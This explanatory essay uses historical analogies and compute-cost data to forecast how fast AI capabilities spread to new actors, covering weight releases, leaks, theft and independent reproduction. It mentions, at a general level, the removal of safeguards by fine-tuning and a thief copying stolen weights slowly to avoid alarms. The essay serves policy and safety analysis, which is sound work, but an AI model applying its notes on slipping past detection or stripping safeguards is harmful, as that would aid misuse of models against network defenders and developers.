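# What the spread of past technologies suggests about how fast AI capability spreads

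## What does it mean to forecast the spread of AI from past technologies?

Technology diffusion is the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it before. When the capability is dangerous, people usually call its spread proliferation. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often look at how long nuclear weapons, jet engines, stealth aircraft, strong cryptography, generic drugs or commercial software took to spread from their first makers to others, and infer how long an AI capability will take.

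Suppose an AI company finds that its newest model can break into a corporate network from start to finish with no human help. Customers can use the model only through the company's own service, where staff watch for misuse and close the accounts of people who attempt it. In a case like this, forecasters hope to estimate how long it will be before a small group can use the same skill without the company's permission. Network defenders have roughly that long to repair their systems.

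In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, puts this interval at four to seven months for recent models. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether freely downloadable models will match the much larger jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Because the measurement covers only existing models, the record of other technologies is one of the few remaining sources of evidence about the next gap.

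### What there is to spread

Current AI models are neural networks, webs of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights. In a training run, a program feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are saved in a file, and anyone with that file, a short program to run it and suitable chips has the working model.

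Running the model, or inference, means passing a question through the trained weights to get an answer. Training and inference both use compute, or processing capacity, which people measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a model as open-weight when its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A closed model stays on machines that the developer controls, and users send it questions through a service, so the developer can monitor it, restrict it or switch it off. Developers cannot recall weights they have published, and users can remove the safeguards.

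The small group can get the capability it wants in three ways. Copying means obtaining the same weights by download, leak or theft. Reproduction means using a separate model that somebody else has trained to a similar level. Distillation means using a model trained on the closed model's answers. The lag is the time between the first model reaching a level of capability and a later model matching it.

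### Forecasting from a reference class

The method behind most historical comparisons comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which concerns the particular case, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. When forecasting sales of a new novel, for example, its plot and author are singular information, while the number of copies novels sell is distributional information. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and Kahneman and Tversky recommended an "external approach" that treats the problem as one of many. Later writers call this the outside view.

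Kahneman liked to illustrate reference class forecasting with a failure of his own, which he described in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023). He was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making with a group in Israel, and the members all wrote down estimates of between a year and a half and two and a half years to finish it. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert in the group how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in less than about seven years. He also judged their team slightly below average. The group ignored him and took eight years to finish.

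Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure for transport projects:

1. Choose a reference class of past cases, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Compare the case at hand with the distribution, and adjust.

Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the adjustment with a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type average 4,000. The publisher thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 per cent of the time. They rescale his accuracy so that guessing, which would be right 50 per cent of the time, counts as zero, which gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. They then move the forecast that fraction of the way from the average to his hunch: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If his hunches were no better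 than guessing, he should forecast 4,000 for every book of this type.

Knowledge of the particular case also narrows a forecast less than people expect. If predictions correlate with outcomes at 0.4, the range of likely outcomes for one book is still 92 per cent as wide as the range for the whole class (the factor is √(1 − 0.4²)). An AI forecaster therefore has good reason to begin with the record of past technologies, however well she understands AI.

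The forecast depends on which reference class is chosen. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup used Flyvbjerg's figures to check the budget of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had added a quarter for contingencies to a base estimate of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. The official tables classed trams with railways, where a project needed 40 per cent on top of its estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget. That gave £357 million, which made the promoters' budget look optimistic. If the tables had classed trams with roads, the extra would have been 15 per cent, giving £293 million, and the same budget would have looked prudent. The tables do divide guided buses this way, counting those on wheels as roads and those on tracks as rail.

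Choosing a reference class is much harder for a frontier AI model than for a tram. The model can resemble a weapon in what it does, a jet engine in what it costs to develop, and software in how it spreads. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a paper on the same forecasting method, describes the choice of class as "both art and science". Kahneman advised trying several classes and thinking harder if they disagree, which is sensible but leaves forecasters to resolve the disagreement themselves.

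The method has two further limits for AI. Flyvbjerg conceded that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that a method built on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes. The method also needs many cases. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 past projects as the usual minimum to get started. Nuclear weapons, jet engines, stealth, cryptography, drugs and software make six, which are too few and too different to support a respectable probability distribution. They can still help explain why one technology spread in months and another in decades, and whether the same causes apply to a file of model weights.

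### Three clocks

How fast a given technology spread depends on the endpoint a forecaster chooses. She may measure the time until a second actor has the capability, until some nth actor has it (such as the tenth state or the first small group), or until the technology is in wide use.

Nuclear weapons spread quickly to a second country but very slowly to a larger group. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Some eighty years after the first American test, nine states have nuclear weapons. North Korea first tested one in 2006, 61 years after that American test. Writers sometimes substitute the length of a latecomer's own programme for this delay. Montgomery (2020), in *Double or Nothing?*, a University of Maryland paper on the spread of military technology, puts North Korea's programme at 20 to 25 years. That figure counts from the start of the North Korean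 effort, so it is a poor measure of how long the weapons took to spread there.

Arguments about AI also confuse how soon a technology is widely used with how soon a second producer can make it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers the objection that unequal access to compute will be temporary, because capital-intensive technologies typically begin with a few producers and then become commodities. The paper finds partial support in prices: running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. This drop is good evidence about wide use, but it has little bearing on when a second company can train a frontier model, because a lower price for running an old model does not pay for training a new one.

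The question about the small group belongs to the nth-actor clock. The second actor to reach the capability will probably be a rival company with its own closed service, which does not help the group. But the group does not need to train such a model itself. It only has to wait until any one holder of the capability publishes the weights or has them stolen. Each new nuclear state had to build its own arsenal, so the history of nuclear weapons bears quite directly on how many companies will be able to train a frontier model, and only indirectly on when everyone else can use one.

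### From access to use

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, new users gain access to it. In adoption, they put it into production or widespread use. In integration, they change their existing systems to accommodate it. In stabilization, other actors try to contain its spread or roll it back. Montgomery's "diffusion" is narrower than the usual sense of the word, because access to a technology does not always bring the capability.

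Each stage has different obstacles. Export controls, sabotage and computer security can stop diffusion. Adoption fails when a technology is too complex for the recipient's industry and training. Integration fails because of bad governance or because a government was never very interested. Several states, for example, explored nuclear weapons and went no further. Stabilization relies on norms and arms control.

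Libya shows how wide the gap between obtaining a technology and using it can be. A. Q. Khan, who ran a supply network out of Pakistan's nuclear programme, sent Libya parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. According to Montgomery, Libya did little more than unpack them.

Montgomery expects the same obstacles to limit the effect of digital technologies, including AI, on nuclear proliferation. But his evidence comes largely from machines that the recipient had to manufacture and keep running. A downloaded model arrives complete, so much of what slowed Libya's adoption is missing, and he grants that digital formats make diffusion much harder to control. The case for delay at the integration stage looks stronger, since an organisation has to change its habits however the technology arrives.

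His 2020 paper also names four ways a technology spreads: buy, beg, steal and copy. The AI equivalents in the last column are approximate.

| Pathway | What the recipient does | Example from weapons | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Uses the market | Khan's team ordered centrifuge casings from a Malaysian supplier for Libya | Paying for access to a closed model |
| Beg | Gets direct help from a government | French engineers worked on Israel's nuclear project | Receiving weights from a developer that shares or publishes them |
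| Steal | Spies | Soviet agents obtained American bomb plans | Taking the weights from the developer's computers |
| Copy | Learns from a demonstration that the thing is possible | Russia and China invested heavily in stealth after American stealth aircraft flew in the Gulf War | Seeing a rival's results and training a separate model |

Montgomery uses "copy" to mean being inspired by a demonstration, which for AI leads to reproduction. Copying a file of weights falls under his other categories. Distillation fits partly under two of them, because the imitator buys answers from the service and may break its terms by training on them.

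A short lag does not prove that anything passed along these pathways. China switched its first bomb from plutonium to enriched uranium after Soviet help, but Montgomery cites an analysis finding that China could have tested its own plutonium bomb at about the same time.

### Five features for comparing cases

To set a bomb beside a pill, one needs features that both possess. Five do most of the work.

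Montgomery holds that a technology becomes more likely to spread as its unit cost falls and commercial demand grows. AI models are an extreme case, because the first copy costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the next costs almost nothing.

Scarce physical inputs are materials or machines that few people can obtain. On Montgomery's reading of the historians, the main obstacle to the Soviet bomb was the supply of uranium, which the stolen designs did nothing to increase. The comparable input in AI is the advanced chip, which limits training models much more than running them.

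Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle or, Montgomery adds, design nuclear weapons. The centrifuge plans Khan stole did not include the designers' reasons for choosing their materials and tolerances. By one estimate Montgomery cites, Pakistan's eventual design took six years, compared with an average of two for simpler centrifuges that countries developed themselves. Training a frontier AI model may well require a lot of tacit knowledge. But much of what that skill produces is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who downloads them can use the model without knowing how to train its successor.

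Legal and treaty barriers include patents, licences, export controls and arms-control agreements. Export-control regimes typically list items that suppliers agree not to sell to suspect buyers, and they generally depend on stopping physical goods. Montgomery found in 2020 that none of these regimes had a robust procedure for technology in digital form.

The last feature is what a recipient needs in order to use the technology. A fighter aircraft requires pilots, mechanics and airfields, while a pill requires almost nothing. An AI model requires chips, or money to rent them, and some skill. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at attacking a simulated corporate network cost an estimated $46 in computing with GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a group attacking a real company would need more than the model and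 $46 of computing, though nobody has measured how much more.

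## How fast does a model spread once its weights are released?

Copying is the quickest of the three routes to an AI capability, because nobody has to train a model. Once the weights are released, the number of copies depends on internet connections and on how many people want the file. How useful a copy is depends on the computers its owner can use.

### From posting to running

A developer uploads the weights to a hosting site, usually Hugging Face. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for a Brussels think tank, put the number of text-generation models there at more than 200,000. Other people then mirror the file by posting it again from their own accounts or servers. Every mirror is an exact copy, and making it leaves the original in place. Someone who downloads the weights can verify them within minutes by comparing a checksum, a short number computed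 from the whole file, while a buyer of stolen centrifuge parts has to wonder whether they match the drawings.

The next step is compression, or quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits and loses some precision. People do this quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and the software firm Red Hat dates its compressed version 15 July. According to Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), going from 16 bits per weight to 4 made the file about 75 per cent smaller. Volunteers compress models further. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released V4 Flash on 24 April 2026. By 11 May a programmer known as antirez had posted a version that stores 284 billion weights in 80.8 GB, or about 2.3 bits each, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), written by a Hugging Face user. He used about 2 bits for most of the weights and 8 bits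 for the parts most sensitive to rounding. This version fits on a laptop with 128 GB of memory.

Some users also adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. One common method trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights unchanged, so people can share an adaptation without sharing the whole model. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident.

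To run a model, a user loads its weights into the memory of one or more accelerators (specialised chips that do the arithmetic) and starts an inference program. Free programs for this exist, but a model with a new design may need new code. Moonshot's latest model did not suit the usual way of reusing earlier computation between requests, so the company wrote a replacement for vLLM, a widely used free program, and worked with hosting companies before the release. Moonshot therefore supplied part of the know-how for running the model along with the weights.

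### Kimi K3 as a worked example

That latest model is Kimi K3, one of the largest that anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters, and a parameter is roughly one weight. At one byte per parameter, the file would be 2.8 TB, or 22.4 trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second (1 Gbit/s), which many offices and some homes have, would download it in about 6.2 hours.

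The actual file is smaller, because Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, gave its size as 1.56 TB when the weights came out on 27 July 2026. Storing every parameter in four bits would take 1.4 TB. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, lists several parts of the network that Moonshot did not compress, which explains at least some of the difference.

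The table gives the arithmetic for an accelerator with 141 GB of memory, the amount on Nvidia's H200. The last row is a hypothetical that applies the ratio antirez reached with DeepSeek's model to K3, which might lose a lot of its ability at that ratio.

| How the weights are stored | File size | Download at 1 Gbit/s | Accelerators needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits each | 2.8 TB | 6.2 hours | 20 |
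| The file Moonshot released | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 12 |
| 4 bits each throughout | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 10 |
| 2.3 bits each (hypothetical) | 0.8 TB | 1.8 hours | 6 |

If everyone who had the file passed it to one new person every 3.5 hours, the number of copies would double each time and reach a million after twenty doublings, in under three days. In practice, far fewer copies are made, because nowhere near a million people have a use for a 1.56 TB file. Demand therefore limits how widely the file spreads, whereas jet engines and bombs are limited by supply.

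Keeping the weights in memory takes far more equipment than downloading them. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of the network is split into blocks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it uses 16 of its 896 experts. Moonshot AI says 104 billion parameters are active for any one token, less than 4 per cent of the total. This reduces the arithmetic per answer but does little to reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts and all of them have to be available.

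Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators joined by very fast links, five times as many as the weights alone require. It gives efficiency as the reason. A business serving thousands of customers needs the chips to work together at full speed, with enough memory for every customer's conversation. A small group with one job to do could use far fewer chips if it accepted slow answers. Dell lists one type of server as compatible with K3. It uses Nvidia's newer B300 chips, eight of which have more than 2 TB of memory in total.

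The group can rent the chips instead of buying them. If an accelerator rents for, say, $3 an hour, 12 cost $36 an hour and 64 cost $192. A small company or a criminal gang could afford that for a few days, though somebody has to set up the system and keep it working, and the cloud provider will know who is paying. It is easier to buy answers from a company that already runs the model. On the day he reported the release, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Each provider can choose to monitor for misuse, as a closed developer does, but a user banned by one can try another.

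Downloading K3 therefore takes an afternoon, but running it privately takes a data-centre server or the money to rent one. A group that has K3 but no accelerators is roughly where Libya was with its centrifuge parts, except that the group can rent the missing hardware by the hour.

### What fits on one graphics card

The remaining barrier falls over time, because developers keep training small models that can do what only large ones could before. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared the best models overall with the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The small models performed as well as the best models had 6 to 12 months earlier.

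Epoch first worked out how large a model the card can hold. The RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB of memory (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). Epoch set aside 6.6 GiB for the cache a model uses to keep track of the text so far, assuming about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for other software. The remaining 21.2 GiB can hold about 42 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each, which is typical of 4-bit compression. Epoch used 40 billion as the limit. The limit for the previous card, the RTX 4090, was 28 billion.

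It then collected the scores of the strongest open models under the limit on four measures, fitted a straight line through them over time, did the same for the best models of any kind, and took the average distance between the two lines. The lag was:

- 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions;
- 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning;
- 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the firm Artificial Analysis;
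- 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers.

LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, is a typical case. It scored 74 on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1, a frontier model that ran only on OpenAI's own service, scored 75.

The four results are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The users' votes, which gave the longest lag, are consistent with this. The size of model that fits on the card also depends on the assumed text length. Models that reason at length before answering can write 20,000 tokens at a time, which by Epoch's estimate increases the cache to 15 GiB. By the same calculation, that leaves room for only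 about 25 billion parameters. However, Epoch counted only models that fit entirely on the card, and a user who accepts slower output can run a larger one by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory.

This lag, as Epoch measures it, is the time it took someone to train and publish a new model, which is a different process from the spread of K3. LG trained another model rather than shrinking o1 to fit on a gaming card. The distinction hardly matters for the small group, which can download the new model like any other.

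*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's index of its work on the subject, lists no later edition of the measurement. The evidence from 2026 comes from enthusiasts. The article on laptops tracked the best open model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose maximum memory stayed at 128 GB. The best model's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Another model the article lists, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 46 and takes up only 15 GB at 4 bits, so it would also fit on Epoch's graphics card. However, the scores are for uncompressed versions on professional hardware, and the article estimates that 4-bit copies lose one to three points. It also doesn't compare these models with the frontier, so it doesn't show how far behind they are.

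Couch (2026), in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, tested whether models could complete a programming task by themselves. The laptop models of four months earlier had all scored 0 per cent. Two new ones, from Google DeepMind and the Chinese Qwen team, scored 90 per cent, in the same range as the closed models he tried. This is one person's small test of one kind of task, but it suggests that what people can do at home can change suddenly even when the lag on a benchmark shrinks or grows smoothly.

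Tunguz, an investor, reports on his blog that Qwen3.8-27B scores a point above GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index with about a twenty-eighth of its parameters. AISI tested GLM-5.2 against its simulated network. If Qwen3.8-27B could do as well on that test, the group would need only one graphics card. But the index does not measure that ability, and a small model stores less knowledge than a large one, so Tunguz's comparison justifies little more than running AISI's test on Qwen3.8-27B. Small models clearly kept improving through 2026, but the frontier was also moving fast. Epoch's method could show whether small models kept pace, but so far it has not.

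### How many people download the weights

Download counts give a rough idea of demand. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), a Hugging Face collection of earlier models last updated in November 2025, listed 220,000 downloads for Kimi K2 Thinking, 96,300 for the first version made for conversation, 20,800 for its September update and 4,700 for the raw model that developers build on. Each model has about a trillion parameters, so few of the people who downloaded them can have been running them on a home computer.

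Download counts are a poor guide to how many people hold the weights. Hugging Face counts requests for particular files over the past month, so one company's automated system can add a great many, while copies from another site or a colleague's disk aren't counted. A better sign of speed is that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on the site in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues. The total matters less for a dangerous capability, because one download is enough if it is by someone who would misuse the model or repost the file.

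### Leaks and theft

Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. The best-known case is Meta's LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files stayed in circulation. About a week after the leak, programmers were running the smallest version on ordinary laptops. The limited release lasted only seven days because every approved researcher had a complete copy, and it took only one of them to share it.

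Theft from the developer's own computers is harder. In the RAND Corporation report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues (2024) listed 38 distinct ways to attack, from bribing employees to breaking into the network, and set out five levels of security against attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. They judged that no developer could at that time reliably stop a determined operation by one of those states. The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. A thief who copies K3's 1.56 TB at full speed over a 1 Gbit/s line finishes in 3.5 hours but may set off alarms. Copying at 10 Mbit/s to avoid notice takes two weeks. The thief also gets none of the help that Moonshot gave to K3's hosts, and may have to write new software to run the model. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so a theft may add one holder of the capability, whereas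 a leak adds thousands.

### Why nobody can take a release back

When the developer of a closed model finds a flaw, it updates the copy on its own machines and every user has the new version. Open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues write. The developer can post a better version, but the old one keeps working on every computer that has it, and it doesn't expire or send information back to the developer.

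Licences do little to change this. Moonshot AI lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute K3. It requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and have revenue above $20 million a year, and asks the largest commercial users to display the model's name. Neither condition applies to internal use. These terms suit a company that wants its competitors to pay it, but they would not stop someone planning a crime. Stricter terms have not worked well either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence forbade it.

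A hosting site can still delete a model's page, refuse to host altered versions, or make people apply before they download. This stops latecomers who do not know where else to look. K3 would be easy to find elsewhere, because Moonshot's own description links to a second site, ModelScope, and the licence allows anyone who has the files to post them again. The companies that run K3 for others can also stop, which might matter more than deleting the files, since most K3 users cannot run a model of this size themselves.

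Such measures become less effective as models shrink. Qwen3.6 27B, at 15 GB, takes two minutes to download at 1 Gbit/s and fits on a cheap USB stick. Once a model that small has a capability, removing the file from a site only inconveniences people who have not yet downloaded it, and the companies that rent out large computers can no longer influence who uses it.

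## How long does it take another developer to train an equivalent model?

If the first developer keeps its weights private, everyone else has to wait months or years for another developer to train an equally capable model, instead of getting the weights in an afternoon.

### What the second developer needs

Reproducing a model takes compute, data, methods, engineering skill, and the knowledge that the result is possible. Published papers and released weights supply only some of these.

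| Ingredient | What a paper supplies | What released weights supply |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | None, though it may state how much the first run used | None for a new model, but a developer who continues training the released one saves most of the original run |
| Data | A description at best | No data, but the model can write training examples |
| Methods | The main ideas, in varying detail | The architecture, but not the steps of training |
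| Engineering skill | Very little | Very little |
| Knowledge that it is possible | Yes | Yes (a product launch does this too) |

A good team that knows something is possible, and roughly how it was done, can reproduce most of its performance. In late November 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, won an international contest by a wide margin. A small group of academics came close to matching it within seven months. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter essay by the researcher Anson Ho, they knew the outline of the design but not the exact architecture, the measure of error used in training, or DeepMind's other training innovations. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their own model, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 about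 90 on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. The academics also used roughly half the compute (1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹), so missing knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

Published methods can also save money directly. One published finding is a rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and his co-authors calculated that this rule cut the compute needed to between a half and a quarter at the scale of the largest language models of the time.

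Data and skill are harder to get from a paper. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, so other companies are paying a lot for data they can't download. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have less reason to do that if they could learn what works from other people's papers.

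### How long it has taken

The table counts from the month the first developer announced its model, because that is when others learned such a model was possible. The first developer's head start is usually longer than the table shows, because it had finished the model some time before announcing it.

| First model | Announced | Later model | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2 (two Brown University researchers) | August 2019 | 6 |
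| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 23 |
| AlphaFold 2 (Google DeepMind) | November 2020 | RoseTTAFold (academics) | Mid-2021 | About 7 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 4 |

GPT-2 was cheap to reproduce. OpenAI described it in a paper but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen reproduced that version by rebuilding the training data, adapting published code from a similar model and using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

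GPT-3 needed far more compute, and few organisations had it. Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-like models in 2022, concluded that a lack of compute had held imitators back the most, followed by a shortage of engineering expertise. The 23 months in the table is the time until a developer shared the weights of such a model with outside researchers. But AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, was selling access to a closed equivalent of about the same size after 14 months. The GPT-4 row is a judgement call, because some smaller open models came close to GPT-4 a few months before Llama 3.1.

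DeepSeek-R1 had the shortest lag, and DeepSeek already had most of what it needed. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known reasoning model, trained to write out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek had recently finished a strong general model, DeepSeek-V3, and had to add only the new reasoning stage of training. Epoch's researchers estimate that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, against 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Those figures would mean DeepSeek matched o1 with a tenth of the compute, but Ho calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used relatively little compute afterwards, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. Ho has also heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

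Developers with similar amounts of compute tend to stay close together in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale, and the top ten, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of each other. At that pace, 0.2 points is about four months of progress.

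### When a smaller budget is enough

A developer with much less money has to wait for the cost to fall. Suppose a model costs C to train, and the cost of training one equally good falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it costs C/gᵗ. Setting this equal to the smaller developer's budget B and solving for t gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If C is $100 million, B is $1 million and g is 3, the wait is ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years.

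The value of g is hard to know. An early estimate comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is about 1.7-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold fall takes eight and a half years.

Language models have improved faster. The usual source for a rate of about 3 is Ho's 2024 paper, which covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI later gave a best guess in its newsletter of about 10 with post-training (all later stages) included, and an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

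The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the least compute needed to match a level of capability falls once some model has reached that level. For each of a series of score levels on the Intelligence Index, the author picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, then fitted a line through their compute over time. The median fall across the levels was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 57, which he rounds to 60.

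| Yearly fall in compute | Basis | Wait, $100M to $1M | Wait if chips also get cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 6 | An intermediate value | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | Epoch's best guess | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The last column multiplies each rate by 1.3 because the rates cover only the number of operations, and operations also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year.

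The wait shrinks quickly as the budget grows. A budget of $10 million halves the wait in every row of the third column, because the logarithm of 10 is half that of 100. For the small group, the formula gives the longest wait, assuming nobody publishes the weights first and the group can train a model by itself.

That second assumption is a strong one. C and B cover only the final training run, not staff or failed experiments. The formula also assumes that the smaller developer can use the improved methods, although companies may keep their best ones secret.

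### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A developer who is catching up can train on data generated by stronger models and use every technique published since the original model. Ho's figure of 3 leaves out gains made after pre-training, where much of the recent progress has happened. MIRI's definition is the right one for estimating when others can match a given model, even if its numbers are shaky.

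They are shaky mostly because there is little data. Each model in such a study needs a date, a score and an estimate of its training compute, and companies rarely publish the last. In MIRI's analysis, the rates for individual score levels run from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Ho and colleagues tried the same kind of direct measurement in an appendix and got anything from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. They considered it unreliable and preferred a different method, which assumes that

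capability = k × log(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of a developer's methods. First they estimated k, the gain from more compute alone, and then they tracked how b rose over time. That is a sensible approach, but their estimate of k rests on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama family. The MIRI author objects that this is less data than the method they rejected. Neither method has enough data to settle the matter.

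Several errors push the MIRI figure up. The method selects the models trained with the least compute, so if Epoch has underestimated one model's compute, that model sets the trend. An inefficient first model also pushes the figure up. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, though training methods had not improved tenfold in that week. After a reader raised this kind of objection, the author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the median looks like the better number to use. He expects about 20 for the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

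Newer models are also more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, which these figures don't include. But a comparison of two models from the Chinese Qwen team supports a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on most tests and took about a tenth of the compute to train.

Improvements in method may also help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If other improvements follow this pattern, a developer with $1 million benefits less from them than the measured rates suggest, and will wait longer than the table shows.

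A forecaster who has to choose one number should probably assume that cost falls by a factor of between 10 and 20 each year. A hundredfold fall would then take about a year and a half to two years, though at a factor of 2, the bottom of Epoch's interval, it would take nearly seven.

### Can a developer with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Ho's essay is about companies that want to compete with the best models, rather than match them later. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho argues that a clever trick narrows this gap only if it helps the poorer company more, and that most tricks help both.

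Richer companies have an advantage in developing new training methods. A company short of compute has good reason to look for cheaper ways to train, and DeepSeek has found some good ones. But testing ideas also takes compute, and most of the compute that AI companies buy goes on experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago group and published by Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

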